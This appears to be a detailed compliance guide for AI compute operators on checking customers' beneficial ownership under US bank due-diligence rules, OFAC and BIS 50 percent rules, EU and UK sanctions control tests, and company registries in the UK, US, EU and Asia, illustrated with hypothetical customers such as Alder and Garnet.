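| State-owned commercial firm | One manager, plus any individual with 25% | Which government body holds the shares and who appoints the board |
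| Private nonprofit university in the US | One manager | Which laboratory will use the chips, who is funding it and who will receive the model |
| Company listed on a major US exchange | No beneficial owners | Where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and which subsidiary is signing |
| Company listed only abroad | Both tests, though the bank may rely on public disclosures | The same, plus any shareholder with special voting rights |

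Funds are the largest gap. FinCEN considers it impractical to look through a fund to its investors because their holdings fluctuate. That is true of a mutual fund that the public can join or leave daily, but much less so of a private fund in which six investors have locked up their money for ten years to back an AI company. The gap also extends to companies that funds own. If an excluded fund holds all of a customer's shares, the bank doesn't have to identify any individual behind the fund and needs only the name of a manager.

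The operator also cannot assume that the fund's adviser has screened the investors. FinCEN had planned to make investment advisers run anti-money-laundering programmes from January 2026. In August 2025 it exempted them until 1 January 2028, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN to postpone deadline for investment adviser rule* (2025).

Trusts cause a similar difficulty. If a trust holds 25 percent or more of a customer, the rule treats the trustee as the owner, and the trustee may be a law firm or a bank. An operator should ask who set up the trust, who benefits from it, and who can replace the trustee.

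State-owned firms that seek a profit, such as airlines, oil companies and sovereign wealth funds, don't qualify for the exclusion that covers embassies. An individual rarely owns 25 percent of such a firm, so the bank usually records one executive. The name of the ministry or agency that holds the shares is more useful to the compute operator, because it identifies the government that owns the customer.

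A university usually has no owners. The control test identifies its president, who probably knows nothing about the training run. The professor in charge of the project and the sponsor paying for it are better leads, particularly if the sponsor is a foreign company.

Of the banks' exclusions, the one for listed companies is the least suitable for operators to copy. Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou and listed its shares in New York in 2014. While it keeps that listing, an American bank has no duty under the CDD Rule to identify its owners, because investors can read its public filings. But the remote access rule treats Alibaba as a restricted customer because of its headquarters, so an operator that copied the banks' exclusion could approve it by mistake.

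The rule also exempts certain accounts, whoever the customer is. One exemption covers loans and leases for business equipment, and FinCEN gives computers as an example. If a bank finances a company's servers and pays the vendor directly, it generally doesn't have to identify the company's owners, as long as the customer can't receive a cash refund or use the account for payments to or from third parties. FinCEN sees little risk of money laundering in such loans. A company could borrow to buy thousands of AI chips without the lender asking who owns it, so a bank loan is poor evidence that the bank has identified the company's owners.

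### What FinCEN relaxed in 2025 and 2026

Under the 2016 text, a bank had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened an account. FinCEN had called the opening of a new account a convenient time to update the information. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, objected in 2020 that many companies open several accounts on the same day and that asking again brought no corresponding benefit.

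FinCEN largely gave way on 13 February 2026. Its order lets banks limit the check to the following occasions:

- when a company first opens an account with the bank;
- when the bank learns of facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures for continuing due diligence require it.

In the last of these cases, the bank may reuse the information it has if the customer confirms, orally or in writing, that it is still accurate, and the bank must keep a record of the confirmation. A routine periodic review does not by itself require a bank to update anything. FinCEN accepted that repeated checks might produce useful information but considered them increasingly inconsistent with a risk-based approach. Banks may still check at every account opening.

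An April 2026 proposal would make ongoing customer due diligence part of the internal policies and controls in banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, according to a fact sheet from FinCEN (2026). In August, FinCEN finalised its 2025 decision to drop much of the separate requirement for companies to report their owners to the government, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

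On 19 November 2026, the day BIS published the remote access rule, FinCEN published a proposal to make the February relief a permanent part of the CDD Rule. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) lists the other main changes. Banks would no longer be able to accept an individual taxpayer identification number as an owner's identifier. They could ask about an owner's immigration status where they saw signs of risk. They could also take owners' details from a third party, such as a data vendor, but the customer would still have to certify them.

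The proposal would leave both tests unchanged. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the 2016 rule and the February order continue to apply until FinCEN issues a final rule. WilmerHale notes that FinCEN must still revise the CDD Rule separately under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, so the procedure could change again.

The February relief makes sense for banks because a second account seldom means that a company has become riskier. But a large increase in a compute customer's allocation, besides affecting licensing, may mean that the customer has a new backer, so an operator should ask for fresh confirmation each time. National Law Review advises banks to show customers the earlier certification before they confirm it, because someone who can't see the old answers may simply say yes.

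Contracts can also help identify a customer's owners. FinCEN has long let banks treat a borrower's promise to report any change of ownership as confirmation, when a loan renews, that the ownership information on file is still correct. A compute contract could include the same promise and let the provider suspend service if the customer breaks it.

### What binds a compute operator

The CDD Rule does not require an operator to use FinCEN's form, its 25 percent threshold or its list of exclusions. The operator's duties come from other laws. US sanctions prohibit American operators from serving blocked persons, and export controls govern who may use advanced chips abroad. FinCEN's threshold also does not apply to the ownership questions that chip suppliers must now ask foreign data centres.

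An operator that copies the form doesn't get the bank's right to rely on it, because the export rules' broad test of knowledge still applies. Suppose Alder certifies that it works for nobody else, and its engineers then email the operator's support desk about a delivery date that Fenwick has set. The certificate would do little to protect an operator that ignored the email.

The banks' procedure is also limited when the customer is a reseller. When one financial institution holds an account for another, the CDD Rule does not automatically require the first to collect information about the second's clients. An operator that copied this approach would record who owned the reseller but learn nothing about the companies using the chips. A better model is the provision that lets a bank rely on another institution's ownership checks if this is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises the other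 institution, and that institution certifies each year, under a contract, that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering programme. Most resellers have no such regulator, so the operator would need a right to inspect their customer files as well as an annual certificate.

### Questions and documents at signing

A form for compute customers can begin with the same personal details that banks collect and then go further. For a contract of Alder's size, the operator could reasonably ask for:

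- a chart of every company and individual between the customer and its ultimate owners, with the percentage at each step;
- the person who manages the company, and anyone who can appoint or remove its directors or veto its decisions;
- any lender or investor who can convert a claim into shares;
- anyone who holds shares or an office on another person's behalf;
- the expected number of chips and chip-hours, together with the run's purpose, its payer and the recipient of the model.

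The last item has a counterpart in banking. Banks must understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, and they use this as a baseline for judging later activity. If Alder describes a single ten-week run but is still using all 4,000 chips in week 16, the operator has a reason to review the customer again.

A senior officer should sign the answers, and documents can then support some of them. The certificate of incorporation confirms that the company exists, and the share registers of the customer and each company above it should match the chart. The articles and any shareholders' agreement show special voting rights. Loan agreements are easy to overlook, but at Alder the loan agreement is probably the only document that mentions Castell's power. Passport copies confirm only identities. All of these documents come from the customer, so the operator should then compare the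 important ones with company registries.

An operator could also buy ownership data from a vendor, much as FinCEN now proposes to let banks do. It would do better to collect the customer's answers before showing the customer the vendor's data, because a customer that receives a completed form learns what the operator already knows and only has to agree with it.

Asking about owners' nationality carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that banks that ask only some customers about immigration status could face discrimination claims, and suggests a written standard that ties such questions to specific signs of risk. An operator that asks where owners are based should likewise ask every customer above a set size, not only those whose directors have Chinese names.

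### When to go below 25 percent

FinCEN allows banks to set a lower threshold where the risk justifies it. One reason to do so is that the usual threshold can leave all of a company's shares unexplained, as it does with Garnet. Another is that several holdings may fall just under it, such as four people with 24 percent each. Sanctions are a third reason, because the OFAC 50 Percent Rule adds blocked holders' stakes together, so five with 10 percent each count as much as one with 50 percent.

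With a 10 percent threshold, an operator would identify all five founders of Garnet, as well as Carl and Diane in FinCEN's example, but would still miss eleven relatives who own about 9 percent each. For sanctions, the operator can instead start with the largest holder and work down until the individuals it has identified and cleared own more than half of the equity. The remaining holders then can't own 50 percent between them. This method doesn't establish who controls the company, or whether someone from a restricted country holds a smaller stake.

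FinCEN cautions that a lower threshold may not reduce the particular risk a customer poses, and that closer monitoring or more information about expected activity may work better. For Alder, even a 1 percent threshold would add no names, because its register lists only the two sisters. The operator would do better to ask who wrote the model's specification.

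## Calculating whether restricted parties own half of the customer

Once the operator has a customer's ownership chart, it must compare every name with the lists of restricted parties. If one matches, the operator must work out whether that party's stake makes the customer restricted too. For sanctions, the test is the OFAC 50 Percent Rule. An American operator may not rent chips to a blocked company without OFAC's authorisation. It must also freeze any of the company's property that it holds, such as a deposit, and report the frozen property to OFAC.

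### What counts as ownership

The rule dates from 14 February 2008, according to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*. The original version, OFAC's *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons*, blocked a company if one blocked person owned at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself was not on any sanctions list. OFAC advised informally at the time that smaller stakes held by several blocked persons were not added together. Two sanctioned brothers with 49 percent each could own 98 percent of a company without it being blocked.

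OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) closed that gap. Since 13 August 2014, OFAC has treated a company as blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it "individually or in the aggregate". It adds their stakes together even if it sanctioned them under different programmes. Suppose five founders each own 20 percent of Garnet Ltd. The company would not be blocked if two of them were, since they would hold only 40 percent, but a third blocked founder would bring the total to 60 percent and Garnet would be blocked.

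Blocked ownership of exactly half a company is enough to block the company. If one of the Birch sisters is blocked, so is Alder, even though her sister owns the other half.

Under the 50 Percent Rule, control alone does not block a company. If Castell were a blocked person who could dismiss Alder's directors at will, Alder would still not be blocked, because he owns none of its shares. The operator would still have good reason to be careful, because OFAC warns that it may later sanction companies that blocked persons control or partly own. US persons also may not deal with a blocked person, even through an intermediary, so an American operator could not accept a contract that Castell signed on Alder's behalf. A few sanctions programmes, including the one on Cuba, do block companies based on control.

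### Working down from the top

OFAC's rule is about property, so once blocked persons own at least half of a company, OFAC treats them as having an interest in everything the company owns, including its shares in other firms. When OFAC calculates their indirect stake in one of those firms, it therefore counts the company's whole shareholding, or none of it if they own less than half of the company. FinCEN instead multiplies the percentages, as most people would.

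An operator can apply this to any chart in four steps:

1. Mark every person and company that is on the SDN List.
2. For each company directly below them, add up the stakes that marked parties hold. If the total is 50 percent or more, mark that company too.
3. Move down a level and repeat. Count the full holding of every marked company and ignore the holdings of unmarked ones.
4. If companies on the chart own shares in each other, keep going round until no new company gets a mark.

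The customer is blocked if it has a mark at the end.

OFAC works through several structures in FAQ 401 on its website. In one of them, a blocked person, X, owns 50 percent of company A and 10 percent of company B, and A owns 40 percent of B. A is blocked, so its entire stake in B counts:

Counted ownership of B = 40% + 10% = 50%

X's economic share of B = (50% × 40%) + 10% = 30%

B is blocked, although X is entitled to only 30 percent of its profits. Now suppose that X sells one percentage point of A and keeps 49 percent. A is no longer blocked, and its stake in B stops counting:

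Counted ownership of B = 0% + 10% = 10%

X's economic share of B = (49% × 40%) + 10% = 29.6%

X has given up less than half a percentage point of B's profits, and B is free to rent chips.

In another of OFAC's examples, X owns 25 percent of each of two companies, and those companies each own half of a third. Neither of the two is blocked, so X's stakes in them don't count toward ownership of the third company, which isn't blocked either. The table adds two structures that show how much the ownership percentage counted under the rule can differ from the economic share.

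| What X owns | X's economic share of the customer | Share that OFAC counts | Is the customer blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the customer, and 50% of a company that owns 40% of it | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| 10% of the customer, and 49% of a company that owns 40% of it | 29.6% | 10% | No |
| 25% of each of two companies that own half the customer each | 25% | 0% | No |
| 50% of a company that owns 50% of a second company, which owns 50% of the customer | 12.5% | 50% | Yes |
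| 49% of a company that owns all of the customer | 49% | 0% | No |

*OFAC Calculation Indirect Ownership 50 Rule*, a guide on the website sanctions.org, calls the method "extremely idiosyncratic". Its results can surprise someone who has just filled in a bank's ownership form. In FinCEN's example, Betty and Allan indirectly own 36⅔ percent and 30 percent of the customer, respectively. Yet the customer is blocked if only Allan is blocked, because he owns 60 percent of a company that holds half the customer. It isn't blocked if only Betty is, because she owns less than half of each of the customer's two shareholders.

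An operator can safely stop checking owners once it has cleared people who own more than half of the customer, but only if those people hold their shares directly. In the same FinCEN example, Betty, Carl and Diane together own 70 percent of the customer, but clearing all three would not reveal that Allan's stake blocks it. Where companies hold the shares, the operator has to apply the test to each company in turn.

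Commercial ownership databases can cause a related mistake. If a database gives a single figure for each ultimate owner, that figure is probably the product of the stakes at each step in the ownership chain. Such a database would list X as owning 30 percent of B, and an operator that checked this against a 50 percent threshold would approve a blocked company. The operator should ask the vendor for the stake at each step.

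### X after the sale

After the sale, X's 29.6 percent of B would still be above FinCEN's 25 percent threshold, so an operator that uses that threshold would get X's name and find it on the SDN List. The operator could still serve B under OFAC's rule as long as X took no part in the deal, but OFAC's warning about large minority stakes would apply.

X may also control more of B than it owns. If hundreds of small investors own the other 51 percent of A, X can probably choose A's board and decide how A votes its shares in B. With the 10 percent it holds directly, X would then control half the votes in B. That could be enough to restrict B under the EU and UK control tests.

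The operator should also find out who bought the single percentage point, because X may have sold it to a friend or employee who holds it on X's behalf. OFAC has issued guidance on such sham transactions.

### The Affiliates Rule

OFAC has blocked few Chinese AI developers. The US has restricted them mainly through BIS's Entity List, which includes SenseTime and Zhipu. Entity List restrictions now apply to a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not to its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed developer can therefore set up a new company, and the restrictions won't apply to it until BIS finds and lists it.

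BIS gave this as its reason for issuing *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule. When the rule is in force, a foreign company is subject to its listed owners' restrictions if those owners hold 50 percent or more of it. BIS copied OFAC's approach of adding stakes together and following them down a chain of companies. Under both rules, control without ownership doesn't automatically make a company restricted.

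The rule covers owners on the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User (MEU) List, and SDNs sanctioned under certain programmes. BIS left out its Unverified List, which names companies whose use of American goods it could not check, because it may be able to check their subsidiaries. It also left out people and companies under denial orders, which take away export privileges, because a separate procedure already covers their associates.

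Under the BIS rule, stakes held by parties on different lists count together. Suppose a company on the Entity List owns 30 percent of a Singapore customer and an SDN under one of the covered programmes owns 20 percent. OFAC counts only the 20 percent, so the customer isn't blocked. BIS would count all 50 percent, and a supplier would need a licence to ship controlled chips to the customer.

If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply. BIS gives the example of a company in which one Entity List party owns 35 percent and another owns 15 percent. BIS generally refuses licences for the larger owner and considers them case by case for the smaller one. It would generally refuse them for the company too, even if the two stakes were reversed. The company also cannot use a licence exception that only one of the owners qualifies for.

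Restrictions on a listed party extend to the companies below it in the ownership chart. They don't automatically extend to its parent or sister companies, though BIS recommends closer checks on parent companies. The BIS rule also excludes US companies, even those that a listed party owns outright. OFAC's rule has no such exclusion, so an operator still has to do the sanctions calculation for a customer incorporated in Delaware.

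The two rules also restrict different activities. OFAC's rule covers nearly any dealing with a blocked company, including renting chips to it. The Affiliates Rule applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers in which the restricted company is a purchaser, consignee or end user. It therefore matters most to companies that ship chips and to data centres abroad that receive them. An overseas data centre operator would be restricted if listed parties owned half of it.

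For many Chinese-owned customers, the headquarters test in the chip rules is quicker to apply. The Affiliates Rule would also cover cases such as a Singapore joint venture where two Entity List companies each hold 25 percent and there is no parent company in China.

BIS estimated that the rule would lead to about 245 more licence applications a year, a small number for such a broad rule. Most of the cost would come from checking who owns each customer. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that nobody can comply without tracing the ownership of foreign end users up to their ultimate beneficial owners. Exporters would have to do this for a great many companies that turn out to have no listed owner.

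### The suspension through 10 January 2027

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

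Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS hasn't changed the rule, which will return automatically when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. A ten-week rental that starts in December 2026 would outlast the suspension, so the operator should calculate listed parties' stakes now, as should a supplier with chips to deliver in January.

### When the percentage is unknown

An operator may learn that a listed party owns part of a customer but be unable to find out how much. Red Flag 29, which the Affiliates Rule added to BIS's know-your-customer guidance, covers this situation. An exporter that knows of a listed owner must determine what percentage that owner holds. If it can't, it must apply for a licence as though the owner's restrictions covered the customer, unless a licence exception is available. The application must describe the exporter's checks and explain why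 they failed. If BIS finds that the stake is below half, it returns the application and notes that no licence is needed.

Lawyers disagree about whether this duty continues during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that it does. The doubt may have come from BIS's first suspension notice, which, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025), listed by number the amendments that would return in November 2026 but didn't include the one that had created Red Flag 29.

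BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) probably suspends the duty. The numbers in the notice go up to 29, but the original rule had only 17 numbered amendments, as ArentFox Schiff itself observed, so the numbers seem to refer to the notice's own list. The notice also describes BIS as suspending "all changes previously made" by the Affiliates Rule.

A careful operator would look for the missing percentage whether the owner is on the SDN List or the Entity List. If the owner is on the SDN List, the operator needs the percentage to apply OFAC's rule. An unexplained stake held by an Entity List owner is still a reason to ask whether the customer is renting chips on that owner's behalf.

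### Strict liability and the limits of name screening

Both 50 percent rules carry strict liability in civil cases, so a company can break them without knowing the facts. Suppose an operator checks Alder's register, finds nothing wrong and rents chips to Alder, but a blocked person owns half of Alder through a holding company. The operator has violated US sanctions, although its care should reduce the penalty. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or about $68 million for Alder's contract.

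Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* explains that BIS will likewise consider knowledge when it sets a penalty, but need not prove it to establish a violation. Under Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows of a listed owner must find out the ownership percentage, but an exporter that never looked for owners is still liable if listed parties turn out to own half of the company. The remote access rule is more lenient in this respect, because it depends on the supplier's knowledge.

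Strict liability makes it risky to rely on screening the customer's name. The US government publishes a Consolidated Screening List that combines the SDN List, the Entity List and several others. It contains only parties that agencies have named, so a search for Company B in OFAC's example would find nothing. The list has never been exhaustive for OFAC's purposes, and BIS acknowledged that it would no longer be exhaustive for Entity List purposes with the Affiliates Rule in force.

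Screening is still useful if the operator applies it to every name on the ownership chart. The operator should keep the chart, the date of each search and the calculation, and repeat the search during the contract, because OFAC can add an owner to the SDN List at any time, which can immediately block the customer.

### Tests that include control

An operator in Frankfurt or London must also apply EU or UK sanctions, both of which can restrict a company because a sanctioned person controls it. Under the UK's regulations on Russia, a sanctioned person owns or controls a company if they hold more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of its board. They also control it if it is reasonable to expect that they could, by whatever means, have its affairs run as they wish. The EU's guidance lists similar signs of control, including the right to appoint most directors,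 an agreement that gives someone a dominant influence, and the right to use a company's assets.

If Castell were under UK sanctions, the restrictions would extend to Alder because he has power over its directors, even though he owns no shares. The UK test is narrower than OFAC's in other respects. Its ownership part requires more than half, so one sanctioned Birch sister, who owns exactly half, would not meet it. The UK's sanctions office has also said that it does not add together the stakes of different sanctioned people unless they have agreed to act together or one controls the other's rights. Garnet would therefore be blocked in the US if three of its founders were sanctioned, but not automatically restricted in the UK.

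Since 2024, EU guidance has used an ownership threshold of 50 percent or more, and the European Commission advises adding sanctioned owners' stakes together. The EU also leaves a company some room for rebuttal if it can show that money or services supplied to it will not reach the sanctioned owner.

Private companies can set their own ownership rules. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic stopped serving companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that companies from those places were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that the change affects companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly,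 by companies in unsupported regions.

| Test | Ownership threshold | Are different owners' stakes added? | Is control enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC 50 Percent Rule | 50% or more | Yes | No, except in a few programmes |
| BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | 50% or more | Yes, across the covered lists | No, but it calls for closer checks |
| EU sanctions | 50% or more | Yes | Yes |
| UK sanctions | More than 50% | Only if the owners act together or one controls the other's rights | Yes |
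| Anthropic's terms | More than 50% | Probably, since the terms refer to "companies" | Unclear if it does not come from ownership |

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, Anthropic's test depends on where a customer's owners are headquartered, and the ban extends to customers who reach its models through a cloud service. The test therefore covers companies with no owner on any government list. An Anthropic executive put the cost at the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a Singaporean one would fall just short of the majority threshold, although the wording about control might still cover it.

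A compute operator could put a similar clause in its own contracts. The operator would be wise to specify how to calculate indirect stakes, because "directly or indirectly" could mean OFAC's method or ordinary multiplication.

### Choosing between a percentage and a judgment about control

The main advantage of a fixed percentage is that two people with the same accurate ownership chart will reach the same answer. An operator can build the calculation into its software, and a customer can work out in advance whether it qualifies. BIS chose 50 percent partly because exporters already used that figure to comply with OFAC's rule. A different threshold would have required them to do a second calculation for every company.

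Control is much harder to establish. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal in London suggested that President Putin might be deemed to control every company in Russia, though it didn't have to decide the point. A month later, a High Court judge took a narrower view in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*. Few operators could predict how a court would treat a lender with Castell's powers. To be safe, many would refuse the customer, and lawful companies with complicated financing would lose access to chips.

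An owner can easily get under a fixed percentage, as X did by selling one percentage point of A. A lower threshold would force owners to sell more, and BIS has asked for comments on whether to adopt one, but owners could restructure around 25 percent as well. A control test is harder to avoid this way because X would have to give up real power over the company, not just a few shares.

BIS's approach falls between the two. It automatically restricts companies that are at least half owned by listed parties, and it treats a large minority stake, shared board members or other signs of control as red flags that call for more checks. BIS can also add a company to the Entity List by name if listed parties own less than half of it. A compute operator could reasonably follow the same pattern by having software reject customers that meet the threshold and sending cases like Castell's to a person with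 authority to ask for the loan agreement.

Neither kind of test would identify Fenwick. If Fenwick were a blocked person, renting chips to Alder for the run could still amount to serving Fenwick indirectly, which OFAC prohibits regardless of ownership.

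## Checking declared owners against company registries

A 50 percent calculation depends on the accuracy of the ownership chart that the customer supplied. An operator can check the chart against government registries, but access and coverage vary by country. Anyone can search the British registry online, several Asian registries are open only to authorities or banks, and the United States has exempted nearly all companies from reporting to its own.

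Companies usually supply the information in their own registry entries. If an entry matches the declaration, the company has told the government and the operator the same thing. Lying to a registry is an offence in most countries, so a match is some evidence that the declaration is true, but it isn't independent proof.

### What registries record

Most countries keep two kinds of record. A company registry lists a company's name, number, address and directors, and often its shareholders. A beneficial ownership registry names the natural persons behind the company and records whether each qualifies through shares, votes or other control. The company normally files the information itself or pays a law firm or corporate services firm to do it.

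The international standard is FATF's Recommendation 24. Since FATF revised it in March 2022, it has required countries to have a public body hold beneficial ownership information, or to set up an alternative that works as well. Countries must also have ways to keep the information accurate and to punish companies that break the rules. The recommendation doesn't require countries to open their registries to the public, so some operators may get the information for free while operators in other countries can't get it at all.

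### The United Kingdom

The UK's register of people with significant control (PSCs) dates from 2016 and is free to search. It covers anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence over it. If Alder were a British company, the register should list Castell as well as the Birch sisters.

The register gives shareholdings in bands. The lowest band runs from just over 25 percent to exactly 50 percent, so a Birch sister who owns half of Alder has the same entry as someone who owns 26 percent. If she were a blocked person, OFAC's rule would block Alder because of her 50 percent stake, but a 26 percent stake alone would not be enough. Open Ownership, a group that works on ownership transparency, has objected that bands make it harder to spot discrepancies and to compare data between countries. The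 operator can usually find exact numbers in the shareholder lists that private companies file, though these lists name only the legal owners.

A checker used to bank forms can also misread indirect stakes. If a British company owns the customer's shares, the entry usually names that company, and the operator has to open that company's own entry to see who owns it. If the owner is foreign and unlisted, the customer must trace ownership through it, but only to someone with a majority stake in it or similar control. If both holding companies in FinCEN's example were foreign, the UK register would list Allan, who has a majority of one of them, but not Betty, who is the customer's largest owner but has a majority of neither.

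For years Companies House, which runs the UK company register, did not check that the people on it existed. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* notes that users searched the register 16 billion times in 2025, although the names listed as directors have included "Jesus Christ" and "Darth Vader". Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they take office. Companies House phased in the duty for existing directors and people with significant control (PSCs) over twelve months. People can verify their identity with a passport or driving licence, through a government website or an authorised agent such as an accountant.

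ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports 12.18 million verified appointments by 11 November 2026, or 86 percent of those due, which leaves about two million overdue. Companies House says in a reply under its *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) that the register shows the verification status of each role a person holds, so an operator can see whether Castell has completed the check as a PSC of Alder.

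The check confirms who Castell is, but not whether he controls Alder. It also doesn't yet cover companies that own or direct other companies, though Mondaq's *Understanding ECCTA* expected that to come later. If a holding company owned Alder, its PSC entry would carry no identity check. People who file documents on a company's behalf won't have to verify their identity until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*.

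Knowingly filing false information can bring up to two years in prison, but the penalties for skipping verification have been small. The first three directors convicted of verification offences, in September 2026, were fined between £80 and £307. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* describes one who signed her company's accounts while unverified and completed the check about nine months late. Another had verified his own identity but let her remain a director while she was unverified. Courts also convicted 131 people or companies of failing to file annual statements, with unverified identity as an aggravating factor, and those fines averaged about £250.

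Fines of that size wouldn't deter a developer with $34 million to spend on chips. Refusing the filing is probably more effective, since a company that can't register can't sign a contract. ABC Money reports that better detection has stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations.

### The United States

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to give the United States a national registry by requiring most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, but only their non-American owners.

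More than 32 million companies originally had to report to FinCEN's ownership registry, and fewer than 30,000 now do, according to lawsuit figures reported in Land Line's *BOI reporting*. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) confirms that FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about anyone it reasonably believes to be American, for example because the record is linked to a US passport.

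Twenty states and the District of Columbia brought that lawsuit on 27 October 2026. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt almost everyone Congress meant to cover, and they want the court to stop the deletion. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* says FinCEN plans to finish deleting by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says FinCEN may already have begun, and that nobody's duties change while the case continues.

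The Act itself remains law. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and on 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges (Pinner, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). A later administration could therefore restore the reporting duty without a new statute, a possibility that National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* discusses.

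A compute operator couldn't search the registry even if the states won. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* limits access to six groups, which are mostly government agencies but include financial institutions that have the company's consent. Those institutions may use the data to comply with laws that protect national security and require them to know a customer's owners. An operator's purpose is fairly similar, but it isn't a financial institution, and the rules exclude general business use. The Act punishes improper disclosure with up to five years in prison, and filing a false report with up to two.

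State records seldom identify a company's owners. Delaware's public record of a limited liability company lists the registered agent, which accepts legal papers for the company, but no owners or managers. The states also argue in their lawsuit that a foreign company can escape the remaining reporting duty by doing business through an American subsidiary. A laboratory in Shenzhen could set up a Delaware company, rent chips in Virginia and report no owner to any registry. To check who owns such a customer, the operator depends on the company's own documents, the stock exchange filings of any listed parent, and foreign registries for companies further up the ownership chain.

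### The European Union

A 2018 EU directive required member states to open their beneficial ownership registries to everyone. On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down that requirement in two cases from Luxembourg, *WM* and *Sovim*. It found that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and that the EU hadn't shown that this access was strictly necessary for fighting money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registries to the public almost immediately.

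The court still allowed access for people with a legitimate interest, and it mentioned those likely to do business with the company. A 2024 directive turned this into a right of access. It covers journalists, civil society groups, and people who are likely to enter into a transaction with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering or the crimes behind it. The registry normally has 12 working days to decide on a request. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these rules into national law.

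An operator in Frankfurt that is about to sign with a French company appears to fit the part about transactions. Its purpose fits less well if it mainly wants to comply with American chip rules, because breaking those rules isn't money laundering. Its application would be stronger if it were concerned about EU sanctions, because the EU now counts sanctions violations among the crimes that can underlie money laundering.

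The 2024 directive's companion regulation applies from 10 July 2027. It sets a single EU-wide ownership threshold of 25 percent or more, replacing national thresholds that are mostly "more than 25 percent". For indirect stakes, it multiplies the percentages along a chain of ownership, as FinCEN does, so an EU registry's percentages won't be enough to apply OFAC's test. The directive also requires registries to verify what companies file and gives them the power to inspect company premises.

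### Asia and the Cayman Islands

Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and mainland China all require companies to record their beneficial owners, but none of them lets the public see the records. Singapore companies send the information to the company regulator, ACRA, which shares it with public agencies. Malaysia has required companies to file with its companies commission since April 2024. Mainland China introduced filing in November 2024, and banks can consult the data. Hong Kong has no central beneficial ownership registry, so each company keeps its own register and must show it to law enforcement officers on demand.

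Ordinary company records are still available in Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and China. In the first three, an operator can buy the names of a company's directors and registered shareholders for a small fee. China's public enterprise database is free, though users abroad often have trouble reaching it. It lists the shareholders of a limited liability company, but for a joint-stock company it may show only the founders and not later investors.

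Many Asian groups place a Cayman Islands company at or near the top of the ownership chain. Cayman does not publish shareholders, but since January 2025 people with a legitimate interest, including some who are considering a transaction with the company, have been able to apply for beneficial ownership information. A Cayman address is also weak evidence of where a company is headquartered. Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman company run from Hangzhou, so an operator that relied on the registry to identify Alibaba's headquarters would get the export test wrong.

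If a registry is closed, the operator can require the customer to provide its ownership records as a condition of the contract. A Hong Kong customer can supply a certified copy of its register of controllers, and a Singapore customer can show what it filed with ACRA. The operator still depends on the customer for the copy, but the customer would find it much harder to explain a false copy as a mistake than an incomplete form.

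| Place | Ownership threshold | Verification | What a compute operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 25% | Companies House verifies individuals' identities | PSCs, directors and shareholder lists, free |
| United States | 25%, for foreign companies' non-American owners only | No routine check at filing | Nothing from FinCEN; state records vary |
| European Union | 25% or more from July 2027 | National registries must verify | Owners' details, if it shows a legitimate interest |
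| Singapore | More than 25% | Mainly the company's own checks | Directors and shareholders, for a fee |
| Malaysia | 20% or more | Mainly the company's own checks | Directors and shareholders, for a fee |
| Hong Kong | More than 25% | The company's own checks | Directors and shareholders, for a fee |
| Mainland China | 25% or more | Authorities follow up errors that banks report | Legal representative and some shareholders |
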